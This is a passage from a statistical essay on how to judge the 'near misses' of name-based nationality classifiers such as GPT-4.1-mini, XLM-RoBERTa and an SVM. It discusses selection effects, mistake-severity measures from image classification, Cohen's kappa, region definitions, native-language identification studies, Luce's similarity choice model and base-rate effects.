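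The full table supports this reply only modestly. From self-reflection to the recall method, near misses fall by 22% and far misses by 16%, which lowers the near-miss rate from 43.0% to 41.1%. The change looks larger in the frequent confusions because the ten printed pairs cover only 268 of the recall method's roughly 1,400 errors. But from the SVM to self-reflection, near misses fall by 51% and far misses by 60%, so near misses make up a larger share of the more accurate system's errors.

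Inoshita also describes the recall method's remaining errors in two incompatible ways, first writing that most of them have both the wrong nationality and the wrong region, and later that they occur mainly between nationalities with close cultural and historical ties. The table supports the first description, since 59% of the errors are far misses, but far misses are the majority for all seven systems.

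### Why better systems are left with different errors

The idea behind the reply is still correct, and it applies equally to the January comparison. A near-miss rate describes only the names a system got wrong, and a more accurate system gets a different set of names wrong. This selection effect can change the near-miss rate even if the system handles every remaining name exactly as before.

Suppose a test has two kinds of difficult names. Some, like Nataliya Moroz, point to the right region but fit several countries in it. Others, like that of the Kenyan Santokh Singh Matharu, point to the wrong region, often because of migration. Say near misses make up 75% of errors on the first kind and 10% on the second (these numbers are invented).

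| System | Errors on names like Moroz | Errors on names like Matharu | Near misses | Near-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 200 | 320 of 600 | 53% |
| Improved on names like Moroz | 100 | 200 | 95 of 300 | 32% |
| Improved on names like Matharu | 400 | 50 | 305 of 450 | 68% |

The second and third systems are both more accurate than the original, but the second has a much lower near-miss rate and the third a higher one. Within each kind of name, the proportion of near misses is the same for all three systems. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the second system had lost geographic knowledge and the third had gained it.

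Because of the same effect, we can't tell from the total rates why the SVM and the language model score similarly. It could be because both systems rely on spelling. But the language model might also use world knowledge to get many of the Moroz-like names right, which would lower its rate, while some other difference raises it again.

### The same dispute about image classifiers

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in image classifiers by measuring how severe their mistakes are. It arranges the classes in a tree, with narrow categories at the bottom and broader ones above them. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one. If we did this for nationalities, a near miss would have a severity of 1, a prediction in the wrong region of the right continent 2, and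 a prediction on the wrong continent 3.

The researchers compared well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Newer networks made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe. Inoshita's seven systems show a similar pattern, with very different accuracies but nearly the same near-miss rates.

Bertinetto and colleagues then tried to train networks to make milder mistakes. In one test with 608 classes, a network with standard training misclassified 31.6% of images, and its mistakes had an average severity of 6.97. A network trained with one of the new methods, which penalised distant mistakes more heavily, had a lower average severity of 6.58 but misclassified 37.2% of images.

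For every 1,000 images, the standard network made about 316 mistakes with a total severity of 2,201. The new network made about 372 with a total severity of 2,450. The totals would be the same if the new network had repeated every mistake of the standard one and added about 57 milder mistakes, with an average severity of 4.4. The average severity would then have fallen only because the new network got more images wrong.

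Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found that this had largely happened. They retrained such networks and sorted the mistakes by severity. The number of severe mistakes stayed about the same, while mild ones increased. They object that an average over mistakes alone improves when a classifier makes more mild ones.

The near-miss rate has the same weakness. If XLM-RoBERTa also mislabelled 500 of the people it had classified correctly, each time choosing another country in the right region, its near-miss rate would rise from 41.1% to 47.3%, even though the model had only become worse.

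Karthik and colleagues therefore averaged severity over all images, counting each correct answer as zero. In the example with 608 classes, the standard network then does better, with a score of 2.20 against 2.45 for the new one. By this measure, none of the earlier methods they tested was significantly better than standard training.

Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, objected to this solution as well. Every correct answer adds a zero to the average, so a classifier can improve its score by making fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are no less severe. Region accuracy has the same flaw, because every correct nationality adds to it. Bertinetto and colleagues had already noticed that the average over all images follows the plain error rate almost exactly. Years earlier, the ImageNet competition's organisers had stopped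 ranking entries by a similar measure because it added so little.

Garg and colleagues argue that a good method should reduce severity without increasing the number of mistakes. On a standard set of small images with 100 classes, their method and standard training both got 22.27% wrong, but the average severity was 2.24 with their method and 2.35 with standard training. Because the error rates are equal, the number of mistakes can't explain this difference, though the two systems may still get different images wrong. To make the same comparison with names, we would need a pattern-only model that gets about 76% of nationalities right, but Inoshita's best one, the SVM, gets 48%.

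Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, write that severity measures are not enough alone and need to be reported alongside accuracy, though the model that does best on one may not do best on the other. They give an extreme example in which a classifier lists its 20 best guesses for each image. The average distance over the 20 guesses is 2.06 whether they are in the best possible order, with the first guess always right, or in the reverse order, with the first guess always wrong.

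### Compare the systems on the same names

If we compare two systems only on names that both got wrong, neither is scored on an easier set. Suppose a language model and a pattern-only model both get the same 200 names wrong. Both make a near miss on 70 of them and a far miss on 80. The language model alone gets the region right on 30 names, and the pattern-only model alone does on the other 20. The near-miss rates are then 50% for the language model and 45% for the pattern-only model.

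The 150 names on which both models had the same outcome do not help us choose between them. If the models were equally good at finding the region, the remaining 50 should split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, gives (30 − 20)/√50 ≈ 1.4, so a split of 30 to 20 could easily occur by chance. Unlike the earlier two-sample test, this test accounts for the fact that both models classified the same people.

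Inoshita gives two names that both the language model and XLM-RoBERTa got wrong. José Manuel Hernández is Guatemalan, but the language model answered "Mexican" and XLM-RoBERTa answered "Dominican". Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan, but the language model answered "Indian" and XLM-RoBERTa answered "Nepalese". The paper presents both as cases in which the language model found the right region. But its other tables imply that Mexico is in North America and Guatemala is in Central America and the Caribbean, and Kenya is not in South Asia. By those regions, both of the language model's answers are far misses, while XLM-RoBERTa's "Dominican" is a near miss. Two names are far too few to rank the models, but this inconsistency is a good reason to calculate near misses from a fixed list of regions.

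Shared errors leave out all the names that only one model got wrong, including those on which the language model's knowledge may have helped it most. We should therefore also ask how much the two sets of errors overlap, as the aphasia researchers did with pictures. Here is an invented example with 100 names:

| | Pattern-only model right | Pattern-only model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 48 | 32 |
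| Language model wrong | 2 | 18 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 66 names. This sounds like substantial agreement, but some of it would occur by chance. The language model is right 80% of the time and the pattern-only model 50% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 40 names and both wrong on 10, which already makes 50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

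κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.66 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.32. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. κ can't reach 1 for these two models because one makes many more errors than the other. Even if the pattern-only model also failed on all 20 examples that the language model got wrong, κ would be only 0.40. So 0.32 is close to the maximum, and the language model mostly fails where the pattern-only model fails.

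The published totals set similar limits on how many names GPT-4.1-mini and XLM-RoBERTa both got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 1,031 shared errors (1,831 × 4,242/7,534). If XLM-RoBERTa failed on every name that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong, there would be 1,831 shared errors, and κ would again be about 0.40. Neither of Inoshita's papers reports the actual number, but anyone with the two lists of predictions could count it in a few minutes. The SVM would be a better choice than XLM-RoBERTa for this comparison because it was not pretrained on text.

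A high κ would not prove that the language model relies on spelling, because any system would tend to fail on names that several countries share. Checking whether the models give the same wrong answer is more informative, especially when that answer is unusual. Many systems might label a Uruguayan as Argentine, but if a language model and XLM-RoBERTa both labelled the same Chileans as Basque, a likely explanation would be that both rely on spelling.

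We can also calculate κ for the chosen nationalities, this time basing the chance agreement on how often each model uses each label. A language model does not always give the same answer twice, so its agreement with itself is a realistic upper limit for its agreement with a different program. In *An analysis of ChatGPT’s performance in predicting countries and regions of origin*, Seboe (2026) had ChatGPT-4o classify the same names twice, five days apart. The κ between the two rounds was 0.841 for countries and 0.986 for regions.

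### High near-miss rates in two other studies

Seboe's main results imply a much higher near-miss rate than Inoshita's. The test had 2,515 names from 63 countries. ChatGPT-4o identified the country correctly for 69.7% of them in the first round and 70.3% in the second, and the region for 95.8% in both. In the first round, then, it got the country wrong for 30.3% of names and the region wrong for 4.2%. Even if every name with a wrong region also had a wrong country, 26.1% of names had a wrong country but the right region, so the near-miss rate is at least 86% (26.1/30.3).

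This is almost the same as the 86.2% in Inoshita's January paper but, unlike that figure, it is a share of the errors. It is also twice the 43.0% that GPT-4.1-mini reached. The studies used different language models, but the difference in names may matter more. Seboe randomly combined popular first names and surnames, whereas Inoshita used the names of real people on Wikipedia. A real person can have a name from one region and a nationality from another, as Matharu does, which can cause a far miss. Such a miss is much less likely with a name assembled from the popular names of a single country.

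The near-miss rate also depends on how the countries are divided into regions. If we divided 63 countries into five equal regions, about 19% of random errors would be near misses. With 14 equal regions, about 6% would be. Near-miss rates from studies that use different regions are therefore not directly comparable.

Popular names are also easier for a pattern-only model, since their spellings tend to be typical of their country. Seboe reports high accuracy for linguistically distinct countries such as Japan, and lower accuracy for countries that share a language such as English, French or Spanish. These results are consistent with both explanations. To tell how much of the 86% requires world knowledge, we would have to train an SVM on other names from the same 63 countries and test it on these 2,515.

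The near-miss rate is also high in a task whose input contains no names. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested how well 14 language models understand geographic coordinates. In one of its 17 tasks, a model has to name the city at a given latitude and longitude. The models failed 92.7% of the time, but they gave the right country in 80.4% of those failures. That is the near-miss rate if we count a wrong city in the right country as a near miss.

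The near-miss rate varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model, named the right city in 1.0% of cases and the right country in 59.4%, for a near-miss rate of 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city in 23.0% of cases and the right country in 96.8%, for a near-miss rate of 96%. The selection effect matters less here than with nationalities, because even Gemini got 77% of the cities wrong. The two models' errors therefore cover mostly the same places, and Gemini is clearly better at finding the country.

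Truong and colleagues conclude that language models have robust knowledge of geography at a coarse level. But nearby coordinates share digits, just as names from neighbouring countries often share letters. Paris is at about 48.86° north and 2.35° east, and many other places in northern France have coordinates that begin with 48 and 2. A model could learn that this combination usually means France without having anything like a map. A table that listed the most common country for each pair of whole degrees would also make many near misses.

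The researchers tested whether the models had memorised exact coordinates. They shifted each location by a random amount, typically up to about a kilometre, and asked again. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 82% for countries and between 6% and 9% for cities. In another test, they gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, the models came within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time. Models that had memorised a database of cities would have come that close more often.

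These results make exact memorisation unlikely, but the model could still be relying on leading digits. One kilometre is about 0.009 degrees of latitude, so the shift turns 48.86 into about 48.87 and almost never changes the whole degrees. A more demanding test would use pairs of places whose coordinates start with the same digits but which lie on opposite sides of a border. Another would express the same locations in a different coordinate system. In one that Truong and colleagues use for a separate task, the point at 19.37° north and 95.22° east becomes "Zone 46N, 732668E, 2143080N", which has none of the original leading digits. If a model still named the right country, it could not be relying on the digits of the latitude and longitude.

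## Check whether the definition of "near" decides the result

The near-miss rates, 43.0% for the language model and 41.1% for XLM-RoBERTa, depend on how Inoshita grouped countries into regions. XLM-RoBERTa labelled 21 Brazilians as Portuguese and 20 Peruvians as Mexican. Each pair of countries shares a language, but these errors count as far misses because the countries are in different regions. Norwegian is the only nationality in the Northern Europe group, so every mislabelled Norwegian counts as a far miss, whether the label is German or Zambian.

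### Working out the regions

Inoshita's tables give the number of nationalities and training names in each region, but not the members. We can recover them from Park's counts, because each nationality contributes 80% of its names to the training data, up to a maximum of 640. Central America and the Caribbean has seven nationalities and 3,625 training names. This fits Cuban, Dominican, Jamaican, Guatemalan, Haitian, Salvadoran and Honduran:

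3 × 640 + 450 + 449 + 406 + 400 = 3,625

Mexican must therefore be grouped with American and Canadian in North America, which gives that region its 1,920 names. The same method puts Egyptian in the Middle East and Tunisian in Africa. Labelling a Tunisian as Egyptian then counts as a far miss, even though labelling one as Namibian counts as a near miss.

The labels can also be ambiguous. In the follow-up paper, Inoshita's recall method labelled 13 Guineans as Australian. Some of these people may come from Papua New Guinea, Australia's neighbour, because Park's single-word label "Guinean" could cover both countries. Their errors would then be nearer than they look when Guinean is counted as African.

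To test how much the result depends on borders, we can also count an error as near if the two countries share a main language. Among each model's ten most frequent confusions, this adds 70 errors for the language model (Cubans labelled Mexican, and Jamaicans and Australians labelled American) and 60 for XLM-RoBERTa (Brazilians labelled Portuguese, and Peruvians and Ecuadorians labelled Mexican). The language model's near-miss rate becomes 46.9% (858/1,831) and XLM-RoBERTa's becomes 42.5% (1,803/4,242), so the gap grows from 1.9 points to 4.4. A full recount might shrink the gap, because XLM-RoBERTa also tends to label Colombians, Guatemalans and Cubans as Mexican. Those pairs are outside its top ten, and their counts are unpublished.

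Using Inoshita's six continental groups instead of the 14 regions would raise the chance level from 9.0% to 21.2% (2,054 of the 9,702 possible errors). NamePrism, a name classifier for academic research, uses another grouping, which sorts 118 countries into 39 nationality groups. It is best to choose a grouping before looking at the errors, then repeat the count with a second grouping to check whether the same model still does better.

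The share of frequent confusions that stay within a region is even more sensitive to how "near" is defined. Inoshita reports shares of 0.667 and 0.600, but seven of the ten pairs printed for each model stay within a region. The reported shares would match 10/15 and 9/15 if they cover 15 pairs. In that case the models differ by one pair, and putting Brazil and Portugal in the same region would make their shares equal.

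### A Kenyan with an Indian name

In the January paper, Inoshita marked "Indian" as the correct region for Santokh Singh Matharu, who is Kenyan. In the follow-up, the self-reflection prompt produced the same answer, but Inoshita did not mark the region as correct, which is consistent with the list of regions.

Still, the first paper's tick is understandable. Singh is a traditional name for Sikh men, Sikhism began in Punjab, and many Indian families settled in Kenya when Britain ruled both countries. "Indian" is a good answer if the question is where the name comes from, but it gets even the continent wrong if the question is where the person comes from.

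This example doesn't favour the language model under either definition of "near". XLM-RoBERTa answered "Nepalese", and Nepal is in the same region as India. Both models' answers are far misses if we go by the person's nationality, and both are in the right region, South Asia, if we go by the name's origin. The language model looks better only if we judge its answer by the name and XLM-RoBERTa's by the person.

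### Labels that overlap

Some errors are near under almost any definition because both labels can be true of the same person. Park identified people on English Wikipedia by their birth-year categories, then labelled each person with the nationality word that appeared most often in the article's categories. If editors had put an actor in two "English" categories and one "British" category, the actor would be labelled English, but reversing those counts would change the label to British.

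The test has 80 English, 80 Welsh and 80 Tamil people because each nationality is capped at 800 names. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 67 of the English and 46 of the Welsh as British, and English and Welsh people are British. It labelled 60 of the Tamils as Indian. Many Tamils are Indian, though others are Sri Lankan, a nationality missing from Park's list.

These three pairs make up 173 of the language model's 788 near misses. None of them is among XLM-RoBERTa's ten most frequent confusions, the last of which has 19 cases. XLM-RoBERTa therefore made each of these errors at most 19 times, or 57 times in total. If we remove the three pairs from both models, we get:

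| | GPT-4.1-mini | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, all pairs | 788 | 1,743 |
| Near misses on the three pairs | 173 | 57 at most |
| Remaining near misses | 615 | 1,686 at least |
| Remaining errors | 1,658 | 4,185 at least |
| Near-miss rate | 37.1% | 40.3% at least |

The language model now has the lower rate. The two-sample test gives a z of at least 2.3 in XLM-RoBERTa's favour, compared with 1.4 in the language model's favour before. The errors are still not independent, though.

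To be consistent, we should also remove the reverse errors, such as British people labelled English. These are also outside both top tens, so there are at most 22 of each for the language model and 19 for XLM-RoBERTa. Removing the maximum number would lower the rates to 34.5% and 39.5%, and XLM-RoBERTa's would still be higher.

The comparison with the SVM, whose near-miss rate was 37.8%, changes too. The SVM's errors on the three pairs are unpublished, but they can't exceed 240, the number of English, Welsh and Tamil people in the test. Even if it made all 240 errors, removing them would lower its rate only to 33.8%. The SVM's rate without the three pairs is therefore between 33.8% and 37.8%, a range that includes the language model's 37.1%. In the follow-up paper, the three pairs account for 162 of the recall method's errors, and removing them lowers its rate from 41.1% to about 33%.

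We can find such pairs by asking whether one person could correctly have both labels without dual citizenship. If so, we can merge the labels or accept either one. Accepting the 173 answers as correct gives the same near-miss rate as deleting them and raises the language model's accuracy from 75.7% to 78.0%.

### Measuring several kinds of nearness at once

A list of regions combines several kinds of nearness. Countries in the same region are usually close together, but they often also have related languages, a shared history and similar names. These four pairs show how the combinations can differ (distances are between capitals):

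| Pair | Distance | Main languages related | Colonial or imperial tie | Same region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian and Russian | 700 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian and Portuguese | 7,300 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenyan and Indian | 5,400 km | No | Yes | No |
| Thai and Malaysian | 1,200 km | No | No | Yes |

If a model often confuses neighbouring countries, the distance may have nothing to do with it. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs of countries:

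| | Similar spellings | Different spellings | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 80 errors in 40 pairs | 5 errors in 10 pairs | 1.7 errors per pair |
| Distant countries | 20 errors in 10 pairs | 20 errors in 40 pairs | 0.8 errors per pair |

The model confuses neighbouring countries about twice as often as distant ones, but only because more neighbours have similarly spelled names. Pairs with similar spellings have 2 errors each whether or not they are neighbours, and the other pairs have 0.5 each.

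A regression makes the same correction for several kinds of nearness at once. Let n_ij be the number of people of nationality i whom the model labels j. A Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, estimates the expected number as

log E(n_ij) = a_i + b_j + c₁ distance_ij + c₂ family_ij + c₃ colonial_ij + c₄ spelling_ij

a_i allows for some nationalities being harder to classify than others, and b_j allows for some labels being common answers for every kind of name. Each c measures the effect of one kind of nearness when the other three stay the same. If c₂ were 0.7, a shared language family would roughly double the expected number of errors, since e^0.7 is about 2.

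The steps are as follows:

1. Merge the overlapping labels, then count the errors for every ordered pair of nationalities. With 99 labels there are 9,702 pairs.
2. For each pair, record the distance in kilometres, on a logarithmic scale so that the step from 500 to 1,000 km counts for more than the step from 9,000 to 9,500.
3. Record whether the main languages belong to the same family, and whether one country ruled the other or a third power ruled both.
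4. Measure spelling similarity by how often a pattern-only model, such as the SVM, confuses the two nationalities. The test has too few names for this, so train the SVM on part of the training list, classify the rest, and rotate until it has classified every name.
5. Fit the regression to the language model's errors, with all four measures included.

The usual standard errors would be too small because the 9,702 pairs are not independent. Belarusian appears in 196 of them, so one peculiarity of the Belarusian names can affect many counts. A permutation test avoids this problem. We keep the error counts fixed and shuffle the countries in the distance table, so that Belarus might get all of Peru's distances and Peru all of Kenya's. We do this 9,999 times, refitting the regression after each shuffle. If 49 of the shuffled tables give an effect at least as strong as the real one, the p-value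 is (49 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.005.

We have to shuffle whole countries because shuffling single distances would produce impossible maps, with A next to B and B next to C but A on the other side of the world from C. Distance is also correlated with the other three measures, and a plain shuffle destroys that correlation. It is better to predict distance from the other measures first, then shuffle only the part they don't explain.

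A clear effect of distance would not prove that the model uses world knowledge, because if the spelling measure is inaccurate, some of the effect of spelling will show up as an effect of distance. We can check by running the same regression on the test errors of the SVM, which has no information about distance beyond what the spellings carry. If distance still seems to affect the SVM's errors, the spelling measure is inadequate, and a similar result for the language model would be weak evidence of world knowledge. A much larger effect for the language model would be better evidence.

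Inoshita's published counts are not enough for this regression, which needs the full 99-by-99 table. The counts cover ten pairs per model, plus confusion matrices for 15 nationalities. The matrices are also hard to interpret. In the language model's matrix, at least 82% of each nationality is classified correctly, including Belarusians, but the list of frequent errors has 25 of the 80 Belarusians in the test (31%) labelled Russian. The matrix probably leaves out answers other than the 15 nationalities.

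### Hindi and Telugu writers

The different kinds of nearness are easier to separate in native-language identification, the task of working out a writer's first language from a text in a second language, usually English. The standard test, TOEFL11, has 100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages, averaging 348 words. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) reports that GPT-4 classified 91.7% of the essays correctly without any training on the task. It most often confused Hindi and Telugu.

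Hindi and Telugu are unrelated languages. Hindi is Indo-European, like English, and Telugu is Dravidian. Zhang and Salle repeat an earlier hypothesis that the confusion comes from the variety of English taught in India. Researchers had reported the same difficulty in 2013, long before anyone tried the task with GPT-4. If the hypothesis is right, a program could confuse the two groups just because their English is similar, even if it had no information about where they live. Its errors would still look like geographical near misses.

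*Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Gemma, a small open model further trained on such essays. Gemma reached 90.3%, and both models tended to label Hindi writers as Telugu. An older SVM with hand-designed text features had reached 88.6%, only about three points behind GPT-4. That gap is much smaller than the 28 points by which Inoshita's SVM trails the zero-shot prompt, so differences in accuracy would distort a comparison of near-miss rates much less.

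Ng and Markov observe that the languages their models confused are either geographically close or in the same family. Many pairs in their second test meet this definition of "near". The test uses Bulgarian, Chinese, Czech, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Five of these are Indo-European, which gives 10 related pairs out of 21, and Chinese and Japanese add an eleventh near pair because they are neighbours. More than half of random errors would therefore count as near. If we count only closer relatives, such as the Slavic languages, the share falls to about a quarter.

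Colonial history may explain another group of errors. When Zhang and Salle did not give the models a list of languages to choose from, the older GPT-3.5 labelled 126 essays as the work of native English speakers. Hindi speakers wrote 53 of these and Telugu speakers 44, but German speakers wrote only two and French speakers one. Germany and France are much closer to England than India is, and German is more closely related to English than Hindi is. But English has been widely used in Indian schools and government since British rule. A regression with only distance and language family as predictors would miss this colonial link.

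Similar topics could also lead to near misses. All the language groups in TOEFL11 answered the same eight essay questions, but a writer may still mention a home town or a local custom. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly such clues affect language models. They added a signature with a name and address that pointed to the wrong language to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers, and told the models to ignore such information. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.5 to 24.6 out of 100.

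Hiding names and places in the original essays hardly changed the score, which was 96.4. The model could therefore classify the essays without these clues, but it relied on them heavily when they contradicted the rest of the text. Hiding them also left other cultural clues in place. When Uluslu and colleagues added a misleading stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar, the score fell to 28.3 even with names and places hidden. To find out why a model confuses Hindi and Telugu writers, we would have to remove references to Indian life as well as place names, then check whether the confusion remains.

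We can also keep the country the same and vary the language family. Amrita's *Shared Task* describes a competition to identify Indian users' native languages from their Facebook comments in English. Tamil, Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu are Dravidian, while Hindi and Bengali are Indo-European. Of the 30 possible kinds of error, 14 stay within a family, so we would expect about 47% of errors to do so if family made no difference. A clearly higher share would suggest that family matters even within one country. The regression would still need to include distance, because the four Dravidian languages are all concentrated in the south.

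More recent work gets around the shortage of errors. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) first hid names, places, nationalities and non-English words in each essay. For each of nine possible first languages, they put a sentence before the essay saying that the writer's first language was that one, and had Llama 3.1 70B calculate how probable the essay was after that sentence. They chose the language that made the essay most probable, and this was correct for 96.0% of 900 essays.

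Their nine languages do not include Telugu, so the most common confusion in the original test could not occur, which probably makes the task easier. Uluslu and colleagues report a previous best of 95.1% on the nine languages, compared with GPT-4's 91.7% on all eleven, though the two figures may come from different versions of the model. The choice of labels affects near misses here, as it does for Norwegians, who have no neighbours in their region.

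An accuracy of 96.0% leaves only 36 errors across 72 possible confusions, too few for a regression. But the method also scores the eight wrong languages for every essay, which gives 7,200 scores. If S(a) is the essay's log probability when the stated language is a, then S(a) − S(b) measures how strongly the model favours a over b. We could test whether the wrong languages that score highest are close to the right one in distance, family, history or style of English.

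Inoshita's data would allow something similar, because every prompt asked for five nationalities in order. For the 5,703 people whom GPT-4.1-mini classified correctly, its second answer is the wrong nationality it ranked highest. Comparing these second answers with the SVM's on names that both models got right would give us far more than 1,831 cases, and both models would be compared on the same names.

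## Allow for common answers and shared names

In each of its ten most frequent confusions, GPT-4.1-mini mistook a smaller or less documented nationality for a larger one. For example, it labelled 25 Belarusians as Russian. The top ten confusions follow the same pattern with the self-reflection prompt, where 20 Cypriots were labelled Greek, and with the recall method, where 16 Irish people were labelled American.

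XLM-RoBERTa predicted the larger country in only six of its ten most frequent confusions. It confused Austrians and Germans equally, with 20 errors each way, and labelled 21 Czechs as Slovak and 19 Kenyans as Ugandan.

If two countries' names are simply hard to tell apart, we would expect errors in both directions. Errors in one direction suggest a difference in base rates, meaning how common each answer is before we consider the name. GPT-4.1-mini can't have learned this difference from the test, which has 80 Belarusians and 80 Russians. It probably learned it from general text, which mentions Russia far more often than Belarus. XLM-RoBERTa learned the task from 640 Austrian and 640 German names, so its training list didn't favour either label.

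Inoshita does not give the reverse counts for the language model, but any pair outside the top ten can have at most 22 errors. The model labelled English people as British 67 times and British people as English at most 22 times, so that confusion is clearly one-sided. The confusion of Belarusians with Russians is less clearly one-sided, because the model could have labelled up to 22 Russians as Belarusian. The agreement among all ten pairs is better evidence than any single pair, but the pairs are not independent, because "British", "American" and "Argentine" are each the wrong answer twice and some of the labels overlap.

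Base rates in the training list can't explain every preference. Inoshita attributes XLM-RoBERTa's tendency to answer "Mexican" to the high frequency of Mexicans in its training data. But the list has only 640 Mexicans, which is the maximum for any nationality. The ten South American nationalities have 6,285 names between them, 115 below their maximum of 6,400, so each must have at least 525. The list therefore has at most about 1.2 times as many Mexicans as Peruvians or Ecuadorians. The preference may come from XLM-RoBERTa's earlier training on general text, or from Mexican names being typical of the Spanish-speaking world.

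### Separating similarity from preference

Psychologists have a standard way to separate these two causes of confusion, called Luce's similarity choice model. It gives the probability that a classifier labels a person of nationality i as j:

p(j|i) = b_j s_ij / Σ_k b_k s_ik

Here s_ij measures how similar the names of nationalities i and j are to the classifier. It equals s_ji, and it is 1 when i = j. The preference b_j measures how readily the classifier answers j, whatever the name. The denominator makes the probabilities for each i add up to 1. The earlier regression has the same structure once we take logarithms, but it predicts similarity from distance, language, history and spelling, whereas in the choice model we estimate it from the errors.

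To find both quantities for a pair, we first divide each confusion rate by the matching correct rate, which cancels the denominator:

p(j|i) / p(i|i) = (b_j / b_i) × s_ij

p(i|j) / p(j|j) = (b_i / b_j) × s_ij

If we multiply the two ratios, the preferences cancel and leave s_ij². If we divide the first by the second, the similarity cancels and leaves (b_j / b_i)². We then take the square root of each result.

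In the following example with Belarusians and Russians, only the 25 errors and the totals of 80 come from the study. The other counts are invented.

| True nationality | Labelled Belarusian | Labelled Russian | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 50 (invented) | 25 | 5 (invented) |
| Russian | 4 (invented) | 72 (invented) | 4 (invented) |

The two ratios are 25/50 = 1/2 and 4/72 = 1/18. The similarity is √(1/2 × 1/18) = 1/6, and the preference for "Russian" over "Belarusian" is √(1/2 ÷ 1/18) = 3. Without this preference, but with the same similarity, the model would label about 11 Belarusians as Russian and 11 Russians as Belarusian. Total confusions would fall from 29 to about 22, even though the model had learned nothing new about either country's names.

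The study reports how often XLM-RoBERTa mislabelled Austrians as Germans and Germans as Austrians. If the model got 30 of each group right (an invented figure), the similarity would be 20/30 = 0.67 and the preference would be 1. It would confuse these nationalities much more than the language model confuses Belarusians and Russians, but it would not favour either.

The choice model always fits a single pair of nationalities, because there are two ratios and two unknowns. Three nationalities are enough to test it. The model implies that the confusion rates from Belarusian to Russian, Russian to Ukrainian and Ukrainian to Belarusian have the same product as the three reverse rates, a property called quasi-symmetry. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic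 violations of quasi-symmetry.

Names could also easily violate the choice model's assumption that similarity is the same in both directions. Many Belarusians use the Russian forms of their names, but few Russians use Belarusian forms. A typical Russian name therefore fits both countries, while a distinctively Belarusian name fits only one. The choice model could count some of this difference as a preference for "Russian".

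### How accurate knowledge can cause a near miss

The ideal guesser uses only each country's base rate and how often each name occurs there. It multiplies the two and picks the country with the highest result. It makes as few errors as possible with this information, but it still makes some when countries share a name.

Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 Argentines and 6 in every 1,000 Uruguayans have a certain surname, and nobody else does. These rates are invented, but the populations are roughly right:

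| | Argentina | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| People with the surname per 1,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Population | 46 million | 3.5 million |
| People with the surname in the country | 230,000 | 21,000 |
| People with the surname in a test with 1,000 people per country | 5 | 6 |

About 92% of people with this surname are Argentine, so "Argentine" is the best answer for a randomly chosen person with the name. But in the test, "Argentine" is wrong for 6 of the 11 people, and all six errors are near misses. If the ideal guesser knew that the test had equal numbers from each country, it would answer "Uruguayan" and be wrong for the other five. No further information about the surname could prevent these errors.

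A model with accurate knowledge of both countries could therefore label Uruguayans as Argentine because it uses real population sizes instead of the test's proportions. The zero-shot prompt, as Inoshita describes it, does not mention that the test has nearly equal numbers of each nationality, but the trained models learned this from their training list. We could add the same information to the language model's prompt. If its errors then became less one-sided, the mismatched base rate was probably causing them.

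One-sided errors are not evidence of world knowledge either. Americans far outnumber most other nationalities in Park's full list, and an SVM trained on all of it would probably also favour "American" when the spelling was ambiguous. If the SVM tended to mislabel smaller nationalities as larger ones, as GPT-4.1-mini does, unequal label counts would be enough to explain the direction of the errors.

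### Estimating the errors that no guesser can avoid

To judge a model's near misses, we need to know how many the ideal guesser would make on the same test. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) gives an example from a collection of 1.34 million names of academic authors, each with the country of the author's institution. The name "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries, and China accounts for 56.5% of the name's entries. A guesser with these counts would always answer "China" and be wrong 43.5% of the time. The paper's classifier also answers "China", with a probability of 0.553.

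Most full names are too rare for this method. Only about 17,000 names in the collection, or 1.2%, appear in more than one country. If we treated the counts as exact, the guesser would seem almost perfect, but only because most names occur in a single country's list. It is better to count first names and surnames separately:

1. For each country, calculate how often each first name and each surname occurs, leaving out the people in the test.
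2. For each test name, multiply the two frequencies for a country, then multiply by that country's share of the test.
3. Divide each result by the sum over all countries to get a probability for each.
4. Take the most probable country as the guess. The combined probability of the other countries in its region is the expected share of near misses, and the combined probability of all countries outside the region is the expected share of far misses.
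5. Average both shares over all the test names.

For example, suppose a name occurs at rates of 6 in Uruguay, 5 in Argentina and 1 in Spain, and the test has equal numbers of people from each. Someone with that name has a 50% chance of being Uruguayan, 42% of being Argentine and 8% of being Spanish. The guesser answers "Uruguayan" and is wrong half the time, but 83% of its errors are near misses. That is almost twice GPT-4.1-mini's rate of 43.0%, although the guesser has no information about where these countries are or what they have in common.

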